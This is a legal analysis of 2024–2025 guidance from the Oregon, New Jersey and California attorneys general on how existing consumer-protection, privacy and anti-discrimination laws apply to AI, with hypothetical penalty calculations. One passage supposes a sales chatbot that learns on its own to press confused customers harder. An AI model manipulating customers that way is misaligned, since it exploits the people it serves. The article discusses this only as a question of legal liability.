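# How the Oregon, California and New Jersey attorneys general say existing law covers AI

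## The four documents and the legal ideas they use

Between 24 December 2024 and 13 January 2025, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of Oregon, New Jersey and California published four documents about artificial intelligence (AI). In all four, the offices claim that laws already in force apply to businesses that build, sell or use AI, even where those laws never mention it. The documents are guidance, meaning statements of how an enforcement office interprets the law. They create no new legal duties, and courts don't have to follow them. If the offices are right, a state can act against many harms from AI with statutes that its legislature passed for other purposes, in some cases half a century ago.

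The Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's ...* (2024) came first, on 24 December. In five pages, Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum's legal staff told businesses that anyone who thinks AI is completely unregulated in Oregon should "think again!" They pointed to the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), which prohibits a list of trade practices, and to its privacy, data-security and anti-discrimination laws. On 31 December, Rosenblum (2024) wrote in *A Farewell Message from AG Rosenblum* that a "tsunami of AI" had arrived just as the state thought its privacy protections were up to date, and she urged businesses to read and follow the guidance. Dan Rayfield succeeded her that evening and took over enforcement.

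New Jersey's document deals with a single statute, the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination (LAD). Attorney General Matthew Platkin and the Division on Civil Rights (DCR), which enforces the LAD, announced the document on 9 January 2025, and DCR's director, Sundeep Iyer, signed it. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025), the governor's AI task force had recommended that DCR educate the public about bias in AI, and two DCR staff members, Emily Armbruster and Kaley Lentini, wrote the text. DCR also wanted to use AI itself. It launched a "Civil Rights Innovation Lab" on the same day to develop technology for its own work, and it had already asked for information about AI tools that could find discriminatory job and housing advertisements.

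California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on 13 January 2025. The general one covers consumer protection, civil rights, competition and data privacy. The other applies the same approach to healthcare providers, insurers, and companies that sell to or invest in them. CSAC's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Artificial Intelligence Legal Advisories* (2025), a bulletin from the state's association of counties, quotes the office's central warning that "the fact that AI is involved is not a defense to liability". Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025), published the same day as the advisories, quotes Bonta's statement that "the fifth-largest economy in the world is not the wild west." The longer quotation in Workplace Privacy Report's *California Attorney General Issues Two Advisories Summarizing Law Applicable to AI* (2025) adds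 that existing laws apply to both the development and the use of AI, so they cover developers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their own business. The California advisories also summarize several AI-specific laws that took effect on 1 January 2025, but those laws are not evidence that older statutes cover AI.

The idea that existing laws apply to AI predates these documents. *California AG Issues AI Advisories* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, traces it to warnings from the Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies under the Biden administration. The Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, also issued a similar advisory in April 2024.

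### How an attorney general enforces a statute

State attorneys general advise state agencies, represent the state in court, handle criminal appeals and act as public advocates in areas such as consumer protection, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*. The advocacy role matters most for the Oregon and California documents. Every state has authorized its attorney general to enforce a consumer-protection statute, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school text. These statutes prohibit deceptive or unfair business practices in broad terms, whatever the product, so an office can apply one to a chatbot even if its drafters had door-to-door salesmen in mind. The attorney general sues on behalf of the state. The office can ask for money to go back to consumers but is not their lawyer, according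 to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101*.

Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 646*, which contains the UTPA, the attorney general or a district attorney can investigate when it appears to them that someone has committed, or is about to commit, an unlawful practice. They may serve an investigative demand, which requires the recipient to testify, answer written questions or produce documents. The recipient can ask a court to modify the demand or set it aside.

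The office needs probable cause to sue, and it must normally give the business ten days' notice. It can sue without notice if delay would cause immediate harm to the public. During the ten days, the business may offer an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written statement of what it will do about the alleged practice. The office can reject an offer that does not promise to repay people who lost money. Once the office accepts an assurance and a court approves it, the state can enforce it like a judgment, but it does not count as an admission that the business broke the law.

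If the case goes ahead, the court can issue an injunction, an order to stop the practice. It can also order restitution, the return of money or property to the people who lost it, and impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for a willful violation. Consumers who lose money because someone willfully used one of the listed practices can themselves sue for their actual damages or $200, whichever is greater.

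The Oregon Legislature also put two limits on the attorney general that bear on AI. First, the UTPA has a catch-all clause for other unfair or deceptive conduct, but nobody can sue under it until the attorney general has adopted a formal rule declaring that conduct unfair or deceptive. This may delay lawsuits over new kinds of AI misconduct that fit none of the UTPA's listed practices. Second, the attorney general cannot use the UTPA's main prohibitions to investigate or sue a state-regulated lender, such as a bank or credit union, over a loan unless the director of the Department of Consumer and Business Services asks.

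California's equivalent is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice. The California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud* page lists an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation as the remedies. In the complaint *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General described those penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. The maximum per violation is a tenth of Oregon's, but an automated system can repeat the same violation many times. If a chatbot made the same false statement to 10,000 customers and a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum total penalty would be $25 million.

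Complaints under the LAD follow a different route because it is a civil rights statute and DCR handles them itself. The accused party must answer the complaint, which then goes to mediation or to an investigator, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *DCR Frequently Asked Questions* page. After an investigation, the director decides whether there is probable cause to believe a violation occurred. If DCR later finds a violation, it can order a remedy, according to its *Division Investigations* page. If the director finds no probable cause, the complainant has 45 days to appeal to the state's intermediate court.

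Two concepts from discrimination law recur in the guidance. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a landlord who runs a screening algorithm only on Black applicants.

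A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. DCR reads the LAD as prohibiting such a practice unless it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve that interest.

### What force the guidance has

A statute binds people because a legislature enacted it, and a state agency's rule binds them because the agency adopted it through a procedure set by the legislature. Guidance has neither source of authority, and the attorneys general's offices admit this, some more openly than others.

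The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General gives the fullest disclaimer. In its first footnote, it states that the document "does not impose any new or additional requirements" beyond the LAD, creates no rights or obligations, and will not substitute for the LAD in enforcement. The office adds that discrimination claims depend on their particular facts, so its examples do not decide the outcome of any real case.

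The footnote follows the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning State agency rule-making* (2012) almost phrase for phrase. If an agency has not adopted its guidance as a rule, the act forbids the agency to use that guidance to add requirements or to enforce it in place of the law it explains.

New Jersey judges have held agencies to similar limits. In one opinion on the New Jersey Courts website, an appeals court reversed an agency's denial of an application to a fund for cleaning up underground petroleum tanks, because parts of the agency's informal guidance amounted to rulemaking without the required procedure. Riker Danzig's *NJ Appellate Division Finds NJDEP Policy and Guidance Unenforceable*, a law firm's account of another case, describes how the state's environmental regulator lost penalties it had imposed under its radon policies and guidance, which contained requirements the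 court could not find in the statutes or rules.

Neither case involved AI or discrimination, but the same principle applies to DCR's guidance. The guidance recommends, for instance, that businesses have independent parties audit their tools for bias. To penalize an employer that skipped the audit, DCR would have to show that the employer had violated the LAD itself. DCR had also proposed formal regulations on disparate impact, including the use of automated tools in employment, and regulations can bind once adopted.

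Oregon's disclaimer is more limited. The Oregon Department of Justice warns at the start of its guidance that it does not cover every obligation under state law, and notes at the end that it is not "legal advice specific to any situation". California's office likewise says it did not try to identify every law that may apply, and CSAC notes that the gaps in the healthcare advisory include federal requirements. A business can take some comfort from New Jersey's footnote, since the guidance adds nothing to its duties under the LAD. But a company could do everything the Oregon and California documents describe and still break a law they leave out.

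Guidance does matter in practice, mostly before a case reaches a judge. Oregon's office can open an investigation once a violation "appears" to it to have occurred, so its own reading of the law largely determines whom it investigates. A business that then settles admits nothing, and courts may never test that reading. The guidance could also affect penalties. The UTPA treats a violation as willful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation, and a published warning makes it harder to claim ignorance. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give such a warning, particularly where the office's reading is itself in dispute.

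### What each office means by AI

The three offices agree that existing law covers AI, but they don't share a definition of it. The Oregon Department of Justice says in a footnote that the term "is not precisely defined" in its guidance. It uses the term for new products that pass the Turing Test, a test of whether a machine's behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. The department also draws a rough technical contrast between older computing, which was "deterministic", with one possible output for a given input, and machine learning, which is "probabilistic", so the same input can lead to many outputs.

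Both descriptions fit a chatbot reasonably well but fit several of the office's own examples badly. The guidance discusses software that screens lease applications, approves mortgages or adjusts prices to demand, and none of these has to seem human. A trained mortgage model also usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same application. Read literally, the footnote would exclude much of what the guidance later discusses.

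California borrows its definition of AI from a federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition essentially covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, whether or not the system imitates a human.

New Jersey regulates how a tool is used, regardless of its design. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General uses the term "automated decision-making tool" for any technology that automates all or part of a human decision. The term covers generative AI, which produces new text or images, as well as traditional statistical tools and decision trees, which are simple chains of yes-or-no questions.

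A made-up credit score shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose that a lender's computer calculates

S = 2I + 5Y − 30M

where I is the applicant's annual income in thousands of dollars, Y is the number of years in the current job and M is the number of payments missed in the past two years. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant who earns $45,000, has six years in the job and has missed one payment scores 90 + 30 − 30 = 90, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment the score would be 120, and the lender would approve it.

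Under Oregon's footnote, the formula is not AI, because it could not pass for a human and gives the same answer every time. In New Jersey, it is plainly an automated decision-making tool, because it makes the lender's decision.

California's definition is harder to apply. The core wording seems to fit, since a machine makes a decision to meet an objective that people chose. But the federal act also describes AI systems as forming models through automated analysis. The formula is arguably AI if software worked out the weights 2, 5 and −30 from past loans, but probably not if a manager picked them, even though the applicant would get the same score and refusal either way.

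The disagreement does not much affect the offices' main claim, because the older statutes do not use the term "AI" and nobody has to decide whether the formula qualifies before applying them. The LAD would apply in the same way if a clerk worked out the score by hand. In Oregon, a lender that lied about how it scored applicants could violate the UTPA whether it used this formula or a neural network. In either case, the attorney general would need a request from the financial regulator before suing a state-regulated bank. The disagreement matters more for a statute written specifically for AI, because its definition determines who has to comply.

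## What Oregon and California say about deception, unfair conduct and personal data

The Oregon guidance is strongest when it deals with businesses that lie to their customers. Most of its examples under the UTPA concern what a seller tells a buyer, and the same rules apply whether the message comes from a salesman, a printed label or a language model. Silence can also count as a representation, because the statute's definition includes failing to disclose a fact. The Oregon Department of Justice concludes that the novelty or complexity of AI does not exempt anyone who markets, sells or uses it.

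### False claims, false discounts and robocalls

Paragraph (1)(e) of section 646.608 of the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), the provision with the widest use for AI, prohibits a business from representing that goods or services have characteristics, uses, benefits or qualities that they lack. The department applies it to a developer that advertises functions its system does not have, to fake product reviews written by AI, and to a generated video in which a celebrity appears to endorse a product. All of these fit the text easily. The department also applies it to a business that falsely presents its chatbot as human. That fits if talking to a person counts as a characteristic of the service, which seems likely when the customer thinks the service includes a human adviser. The department does not claim that a business must always disclose that its chatbot is not human.

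The Oregon Supreme Court has made paragraph (1)(e) easier to enforce. In *State ex rel Rosenblum v. Living Essentials, LLC*, Justice Garrett (2023) considered advertisements claiming that the vitamins and amino acids in the drink 5-hour Energy provide energy and focus. The lower courts had required the state to prove that such claims were material to consumers' purchasing decisions. Garrett held that the paragraph contains no such requirement, and rejected the argument that its absence makes the paragraph violate free speech on its face. So if a company passes off its chatbot as human, the state does not have to prove that this mattered to customers' purchasing decisions. But the trial judge had treated some of the drink's claims as "puffery", exaggeration too vague to count as a statement of fact, and much AI advertising would qualify.

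For false discounts, the department relies on paragraph (1)(j), which covers misleading statements about the reasons for, existence of or size of a price reduction. The department's example is an AI-generated email advertising a "flash sale" when the same discount runs all year. Shoppers can also sue over false discounts if they lose money. According to *Oregon SCt rules on "ascertainable loss" in false discount case* (2023), the state's supreme court ruled, in response to a question from a federal appeals court, that a customer suffers a loss when she buys outlet goods at a fictitious markdown and would not otherwise have bought them.

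The price-gouging example is sound but narrow, because the rule applies only during a declared emergency. A business may not then charge an unconscionably excessive price for essentials such as lodging, even if software set the price. At other times, the rule does not stop an algorithm from tripling the price of a hotel room.

The robocall example relies on paragraph (1)(ff) of the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 646.608*, which makes it an unlawful trade practice to violate either of two other sections, one of which protects people on the do-not-call list. The department describes the offense as using an AI-generated voice to misrepresent matters such as who is calling and why. Under that description, an AI-generated voice would not make a call unlawful without a misrepresentation.

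The UTPA also has gaps that affect whole industries. It covers goods and services that people may buy mainly for household use, or for any purpose after a telephone solicitation, and it excludes insurance. *Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA) in Oregon*, slides by Wu, a policy adviser to Attorney General Rayfield, also lists an exclusion for conduct under the state's residential landlord and tenant act. One of the guidance's opening examples is a rental company that screens lease applications with AI. The UTPA may not apply to that company, although anti-discrimination law still could.

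### Defects the seller should have known about

The department's reading of the law is weakest on defects. Paragraph (1)(t) requires a seller to disclose any "known material defect or material nonconformity" when it delivers a product. The department goes further, warning developers and deployers that they may be liable if they know or have "reason to know" that a product often produces falsehoods and don't disclose it.

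Paragraph (1)(t) uses the word "known," which is a narrower standard than "reason to know." A developer that tested its model and found that it invents legal citations knows about the problem, while one that never ran a test may have had every reason to suspect it without knowing. The UTPA does use the phrase "knew or should have known," but only to define a willful violation, which matters for penalties and private lawsuits. The same chapter's section on debt collectors prohibits threats to enforce a right "while knowing or having reason to know" that the right does not exist. Because the legislature used the broader standard elsewhere, a court would probably treat its absence from paragraph (1)(t) as deliberate.

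The state has a better route. *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Johnson & Johnson* (2015) concerned batches of the painkiller Motrin that did not dissolve properly. The company told the federal regulator about the problem but not shops or customers, and later sent "secret shoppers" to buy back what remained. They found only 41 of the 828 suspect vials shipped to Oregon. The company argued that it could not be liable for hiding a mere risk of a defect, because a risk was not a "fact." Chief Judge Haselton held that a known material risk is a fact, and that a company can violate the UTPA by concealing it.

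That reasoning suits AI well. A developer whose tests show that its model gives a false answer 4 times in 100 knows the risk, even though it cannot tell a customer which answers will be wrong. The state's claims against Johnson & Johnson relied on paragraph (1)(e) and other provisions, not on (1)(t), and Garrett confirmed that willfulness is not an element of a violation of section 646.608(1). A court could therefore find that a developer violated (1)(e) without deciding what "known" means in (1)(t). But Haselton's decision concerned a risk that the company allegedly knew about, so it does not establish a duty to disclose risks that a company merely should have discovered.

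### Customers who never dealt with the developer

The department claims a misrepresentation can violate the UTPA even if the business did not make it directly to the consumer, so a developer may be liable to "downstream consumers" who use its model through another company's product. The Motrin case gives this some support, because Johnson & Johnson's pills reached Oregonians through retailers and the appeals court let the state's lawsuit proceed. But the court was ruling on whether the state could bring its claims, and for that purpose it assumed the state's allegations were true.

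A consumer's own lawsuit is harder because the consumer must prove a loss and a willful violation, while the state needs to prove neither to get an injunction. Private suits under the UTPA also don't cover some kinds of harm. Women who blamed a contraceptive device for their infertility could not use the UTPA to recover for personal injury, according to a case note in the Oregon Legislature's *Trade Practices and Antitrust Regulation*. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, a person injured by taking it would likewise have to rely on another area of law, such as product liability. The department's phrase "the harm its products cause" therefore covers more than a private UTPA suit does.

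### Unfair conduct that Oregon's list leaves out

Some harmful uses of AI involve no false statement. The UTPA addresses these mainly by banning "unconscionable tactics" in sales, rentals and debt collection. The statute's examples include knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance and knowingly letting a customer enter a deal that brings them no material benefit, but other tactics can also qualify. A company that told its sales chatbot to press harder whenever a customer seemed confused would clearly risk liability. If the chatbot learned the tactic on its own because it raised sales, the state would have difficulty proving that anyone acted "knowingly", at least until someone at the company noticed. The state could still argue that the tactic was unconscionable in a way the examples do not cover. Only public prosecutors can bring a case over unconscionable tactics, because private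 suits under the UTPA are limited to the practices in section 646.608.

To act against unfair conduct outside sales and debt collection, the state would usually need to use the catch-all clause, which requires a formal rule. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Administrative Rules* include rules on "free" offers, vehicle advertising and gasoline prices. Another rule declares it unfair or deceptive to mislead people about who is behind a sweepstakes, and it would also apply to a promotion written by AI. In August 2026, the Oregon Department of Justice's *Rulemaking* page listed no proposed or recently adopted rules in this division.

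The Oregon Legislature's 2021 bill *HB 2636* would have let the attorney general add unlawful practices to section 646.607 by rule. Its wording does not appear in the Oregon Legislature's *2025 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2025), so the section covers only the unfair conduct it lists. For example, a free companion app that keeps lonely users talking for hours, without lying to them or selling them anything, does not clearly violate any of its paragraphs.

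### California's three kinds of unfair competition

California's UCL has no such list, and a practice violates it by being any one of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

Under the "unlawful" prong, the attorney general can treat a violation of almost any other statute as unfair competition and seek an injunction and civil penalties, even if that statute provides neither. Bonta's office applies this to companies that use AI to impersonate real people for money, which the Penal Code already prohibits. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the business intended to deceive anyone. The office's examples include a company that claims its product runs entirely on AI when people do some of the work, and one that claims without basis that its system is free from bias. The state's False Advertising Law prohibits many of the same claims, but only if the business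 knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that they were untrue or misleading.

Oregon's law has no equivalent of California's "unfair" prong. In the general advisory, Bonta's office describes a use of AI as unfair if its negative effects outweigh its usefulness, among other tests. The companion app could fail that test even if it made no false statements. But a balancing test makes it hard for a business to know in advance what counts as unfair, and California courts have not always used one. Some have required the practice to go against a policy already declared in a statute or the constitution. The state's supreme court had not settled which test applies in consumer cases when the office wrote its advisory, and the office chose wording that favors enforcement.

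California's advisory warns that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product if it knows, or should have known, that someone will use it to break the law. It cites *People v. Toomey*, a 1984 appeals court decision that a defendant can violate the state's Unfair Competition Law by aiding and abetting someone else. Aiding and abetting ordinarily requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so *Toomey* is weak support for the "should have known" standard. In a later case, *Emery v. Visa*, another appeals court refused to hold Visa liable for merchants' illegal lottery mailings because it had neither taken part in the mailings nor controlled them. Under these cases, a developer that sells a voice-cloning tool to a known fraudster faces a real risk of liability. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers is probably safe unless it learns of a particular scheme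 and helps it.

The California office's boldest claim is that developers and users of AI "must" ensure that their systems are tested and validated, and audited where appropriate. CSAC took the office's language about responsibility literally, telling California's counties that businesses "are required to understand" their AI systems. The office cites no law, however, that imposes a general duty to test or audit. Testing is prudent, since a company that advertises an accuracy rate it never measured risks a false-advertising lawsuit. But a company that makes no accuracy claim and harms nobody does not violate the UCL merely by skipping an audit. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) describes the office as willing to "push the limits" of existing law, which seems fair here.

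Bonta's office warns that even inadvertent harm to competition from AI systems, such as those that set prices, may violate state law. That warning needs qualifying, because the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, chiefly concerns agreements between businesses. It covers two rival landlords who agree to follow the same pricing software, but not two who independently buy different programs and end up charging similar rents, unless there is evidence that they coordinated.

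### Personal data

Oregon's privacy claims are more specific because the OCPA, which took effect in 2024, was written for companies that process data on a large scale. According to the Oregon Department of Justice, a developer that trains a model on personal data must disclose this clearly in its privacy notice and get explicit consent before using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A developer that buys a data set may be a "controller", the OCPA's term for a company that decides why and how to process data, and would then have the same duties as the company that collected the data.

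The department also rejects the common practice of quietly rewriting a privacy notice so that data collected for one purpose can be used for AI training. It says the company must obtain consent for "any new or secondary uses". The principle is right but the wording is too broad, since the OCPA requires consent only when the new use is not reasonably necessary for, and compatible with, the purposes the company originally disclosed. A shop could argue that using old support chats to improve its own support chatbot is compatible with those purposes, but it would have almost no basis for saying the same about selling the chats to a developer of a general-purpose model.

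People can withdraw consent, and the company then has 15 days to stop processing their data. They can also opt out of profiling (automated evaluation of a person) when it is used in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those on housing, education or lending. A company must carry out a data protection assessment before it processes data for such profiling or in other ways that carry a heightened risk. The department considers that feeding consumer data into AI models "likely poses heightened risks", so in its view many AI projects need an assessment. It is more cautious about deletion, writing that companies must "consider how to respect" deletion requests when they use AI models. This leaves open whether a developer has to retrain a model that has already learned from the data.

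The guidance doesn't explain two limits on the OCPA. The act applies only to a business that handles the personal data of at least 100,000 Oregon consumers in a year, not counting data it uses solely to complete a payment. The threshold drops to 25,000 if the business earns at least a quarter of its revenue from selling personal data. A local clinic's AI start-up may well be too small to be covered. The act's definition of personal data also excludes information that is lawfully available in government records or widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. The department points out that generative AI systems have ingested "billions of words, images and other content", often including personal data. Much of that came from public web pages, so the act may not cover a large part of this training data.

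Smaller companies still have duties under other laws. The Oregon Consumer Information Protection Act requires any business that holds certain personal information to safeguard it and to notify people of many security breaches. Violating the Act is also an unlawful trade practice. Under ORS 646.607(12), a company of any size violates the UTPA if it uses customers' information in a way that is materially inconsistent with what it published on its website or in a consumer agreement. For example, a small app would violate this provision if it published a promise never to share users' messages and then sold them as training data. The provision does not apply if the company published nothing about how it would use the information.

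California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, also applies mostly to larger businesses and exempts publicly available information. Its strongest limit on AI is that a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with it. Bonta's office also cites the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretap law that generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. The law clearly applies to an AI note-taker that silently joins a confidential call, but courts have disagreed about whether a vendor whose customer-service software records a chat is an eavesdropper or merely the business's recording device. The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act protects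 patient records, so a hospital needs the patients' authorization or a specific exception to give them to an AI developer.

### Doctors, insurers and AI in California

The healthcare advisory relies on the older idea that only a licensed human may practice medicine. Bonta's office argues that a doctor therefore cannot delegate the practice of medicine to AI. This plainly rules out a chatbot that diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs on its own. The advisory gives less guidance about a doctor who approves an AI system's diagnosis after a ten-second glance. The doctor has formally made the decision, but whether that counts as medical judgment or delegation would depend on the facts.

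The office also cites the ban on the corporate practice of medicine, which denies professional powers to corporations and "other artificial legal entities". That phrase refers to companies, not AI. The ban matters because a company usually owns the software. If a hospital chain's management programs a system to overrule its doctors' treatment decisions, the chain may be practicing medicine illegally.

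For insurers, the advisory cites both old and new law. California already allowed only licensed physicians and other qualified professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, repeats that rule for AI and adds requirements for the tool itself. A health plan's system must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot base its decision solely on data about a group. The older rule supports the office's claim that existing law covers AI, but the requirements for the tool are weaker evidence because the legislature thought it necessary to pass them.

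### A chatbot that invents a refund

A hypothetical case shows how the two consumer-protection statutes would work. An online shop's chatbot tells 2,000 headphone buyers that they can return their headphones within 90 days for a full refund, even after opening the box. The shop has no such policy, and the language model generated the promise without anyone at the shop writing it.

Suppose first that all the buyers live in Oregon. The refund right is arguably a "benefit" that the headphones do not have, so promising it would violate paragraph (1)(e). Paragraph (1)(k), which the guidance does not discuss, may fit better because it prohibits false or misleading representations about "the nature of the transaction". The state must prove that the shop made the representation in the course of its business and that it was false. Wu gives the standard of proof as a preponderance of the evidence,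 meaning more likely than not. The state does not have to show that any buyer relied on the promise or lost money. The shop could object that the software made the promise, but the shop put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and the UTPA has no exception for answers the shop did not expect.

That would be enough for an injunction. For a penalty, the state must also prove that the violation was willful, which Wu equates with ordinary negligence. Say that the first complaint arrived after 500 promises and the shop left the chatbot running. The state would then have a strong case on the other 1,500, and if a court counted each promise as a violation, the maximum penalty would be

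1,500 × $25,000 = $37.5 million.

If the court decided that the shop should have tested the chatbot before launch, all 2,000 promises could count and the maximum would rise to $50 million. A judge could set a far smaller sum in either case. The buyers could also sue, but to recover the statutory $200 each in a class action, they would have to prove that they lost money and that the shop acted recklessly or knowingly.

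Now move the 2,000 buyers to California. The promise is "fraudulent" under the UCL because it was likely to deceive them. It is also "unlawful", because the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits a business from claiming that a transaction confers rights that it does not. The attorney general would not have to prove that the shop was negligent. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who received the false statements, which here gives a maximum of

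2,000 × $2,500 = $5 million.

The False Advertising Law allows $2,500 per violation on top of the UCL penalty if the shop knew or should have known that the promise was false. That would bring the total to $10 million, not counting an extra penalty for elderly or disabled victims. California's attorney general could win a penalty with less proof than Oregon's would need, but the maximum would be a fifth as large.

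## What the three offices say about discrimination by automated tools

The shop's chatbot breaks the law by telling customers something false. Software that ranks job applicants or screens tenants can harm people without telling them anything. In those cases consumer-protection law is of little use, but discrimination law may still apply. New Jersey's guidance is entirely about this kind of harm, while California and Oregon cover it much more briefly.

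### New Jersey's argument

The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General starts from the fact that the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD) makes no distinction according to how discrimination happens. The statute prohibits discrimination in employment, housing, credit, contracting and places of public accommodation, such as shops and schools.

The office then argues that a violation of the LAD does not require intent. It cites *Lehmann v. Toys 'R' Us*, a 1993 decision in which the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that the LAD "is not a fault- or intent-based statute". *Lehmann* was about sexual harassment, so it does not settle how a court should treat a scoring model, but the court stated the principle in general terms.

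Finally, the office holds businesses responsible for tools they bought. It reasons that relying on a vendor's software is a company's own policy, so the company is liable for it even if nobody there understands how the software works. This matters because AI tools are already common in hiring. In a Rutgers University survey that the office cites, 63% of the New Jersey employers who responded used at least one AI-enabled tool to recruit or hire, and 47% agreed that such tools might lead to unfair outcomes. The office's argument is sensible, but the office supports it with federal guidance and a state rule that was still a draft, not with a New Jersey decision about bought software.

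### How bias gets into a tool

The office explains that bias can enter when a developer designs or trains a tool, or when a business starts using it. Its example of bias from design is software the Internal Revenue Service used to choose taxpayers for audits. The original tool predicted how likely someone was to have misreported their taxes, and it disproportionately selected Black and lower-income people. A redesigned version predicted how much tax a person had underreported, and it selected more people who were not Black or who had higher incomes.

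The office's example of biased training is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to spot likely shoplifters. The commission alleged that the system disproportionately misidentified Black, Latino, Asian and female customers as likely shoplifters, and that Rite Aid had built the system's database from low-quality images. The example is imperfect because even a well-trained model can fail when it has to compare a customer's face with a blurred picture.

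The deployment example is PredPol, a discontinued program that police used to predict where crime would occur. Researchers simulated its use, assuming officers would observe more crime wherever the program sent them. They fed those extra crimes back into the program, which then predicted still more crime in the same neighborhoods. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had obtained PredPol but said they never used its predictions to direct patrols.

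### Proxies, unequal effects and a typing test

A tool can discriminate without recording anyone's race or origin. The office gives the example of a landlord who uses software to favor applicants with an individual taxpayer identification number over those with a Social Security number, because he thinks immigrants are less likely to complain about defects. Only certain immigrants can get such a number, so he is in effect choosing tenants by national origin. The office treats this as disparate treatment.

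The landlord's motive makes that an easy case. The office adds that relying on a "close proxy" for a protected characteristic may be disparate treatment even if the tool doesn't use the characteristic directly. It does not say how close the proxy must be. A model that learns to mark down certain ZIP codes is harder to classify, since people of every race may live in them. A complainant would probably do better to argue disparate impact, which requires no proof of motive. The office's example of disparate impact is a store that uses facial recognition to keep out former shoplifters and wrongly flags customers in religious headwear more often than other customers.

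The LAD also requires reasonable accommodation, such as for a disability or religion, if the business knew or should have known of the need and can meet it without undue hardship. For example, an employer's typing test might not register a non-traditional keyboard. An applicant who uses one because of a disability would then get a score that doesn't measure how fast she types. She doesn't need statistics about other applicants to prove her claim, so this is the most practical claim for someone who is the only person a tool has harmed.

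### Old law and a draft rule

The core of the guidance restates existing law. In *Gerety v. Atlantic City Hilton Casino Resort* (2005), the New Jersey Supreme Court acknowledged both disparate treatment and disparate impact as theories under the LAD, although the pregnant employee who sued lost her case. The court's reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program applies the policy.

The guidance has weaker support for what it says about testing. The office writes that a business's bias tests, or its failure to run any, may be relevant to whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. It cites the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024), a June proposal that did not yet bind anyone.

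DCR was also still changing that proposal. The June text excused a harmful practice if it served a sufficient interest and no less discriminatory, "equally effective" alternative existed. In November, DCR's *Notice of Proposed Substantial Changes Upon Adoption* (2024) proposed deleting "equally effective" and invited comments until 17 January 2025, eight days after the guidance came out. The guidance omits those two words but cites the June version. In DCR's defence, a state appeals court had described the test without them in 2004.

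### What the final rule added

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 as chapter 13:16 of the New Jersey Administrative Code and, unlike the guidance, is binding. It defines "automated employment decision tools" broadly enough to include software that merely aids a human decision. In one example, a tool compares applicants with a computer science company's employees, who are mostly white men. The tool may score a woman lower because her résumé lists "women's field hockey" instead of football.

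In New Jersey, a tool that screens applicants by schedule must give them a way to request an accommodation, which protects, for example, someone who cannot work on Saturdays for religious reasons. An employer's use of an inadequately tested tool "may have a disparate impact", but the complainant must still prove the impact with evidence. If a business's practice has a disparate impact and relies on a vendor's product, the business must take reasonable steps to ensure that the product complies with the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD).

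In its responses to comments, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) explained that reasonable steps are not a complete defense if the tool still discriminates. The draft rule had included an example that seemed to excuse an employer that took such steps, but DCR removed it after the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey objected. DCR rejected the group's request to make businesses disclose their use of automated tools, at least in this rule, so an applicant may never learn that software rejected her.

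Business groups objected to much of the rule. Bankers argued that DCR had ignored the cost to small firms and asked for a safe harbor for lenders that follow federal fair-lending law. DCR replied that the rule codified existing law and that the LAD gave the agency no power to create such an exemption. Insurers argued that the LAD did not cover them. DCR deleted the definitions that mentioned insurance, but said that the deletion did not change the LAD's reach and that the statute has "some application" to insurers that make or buy loans.

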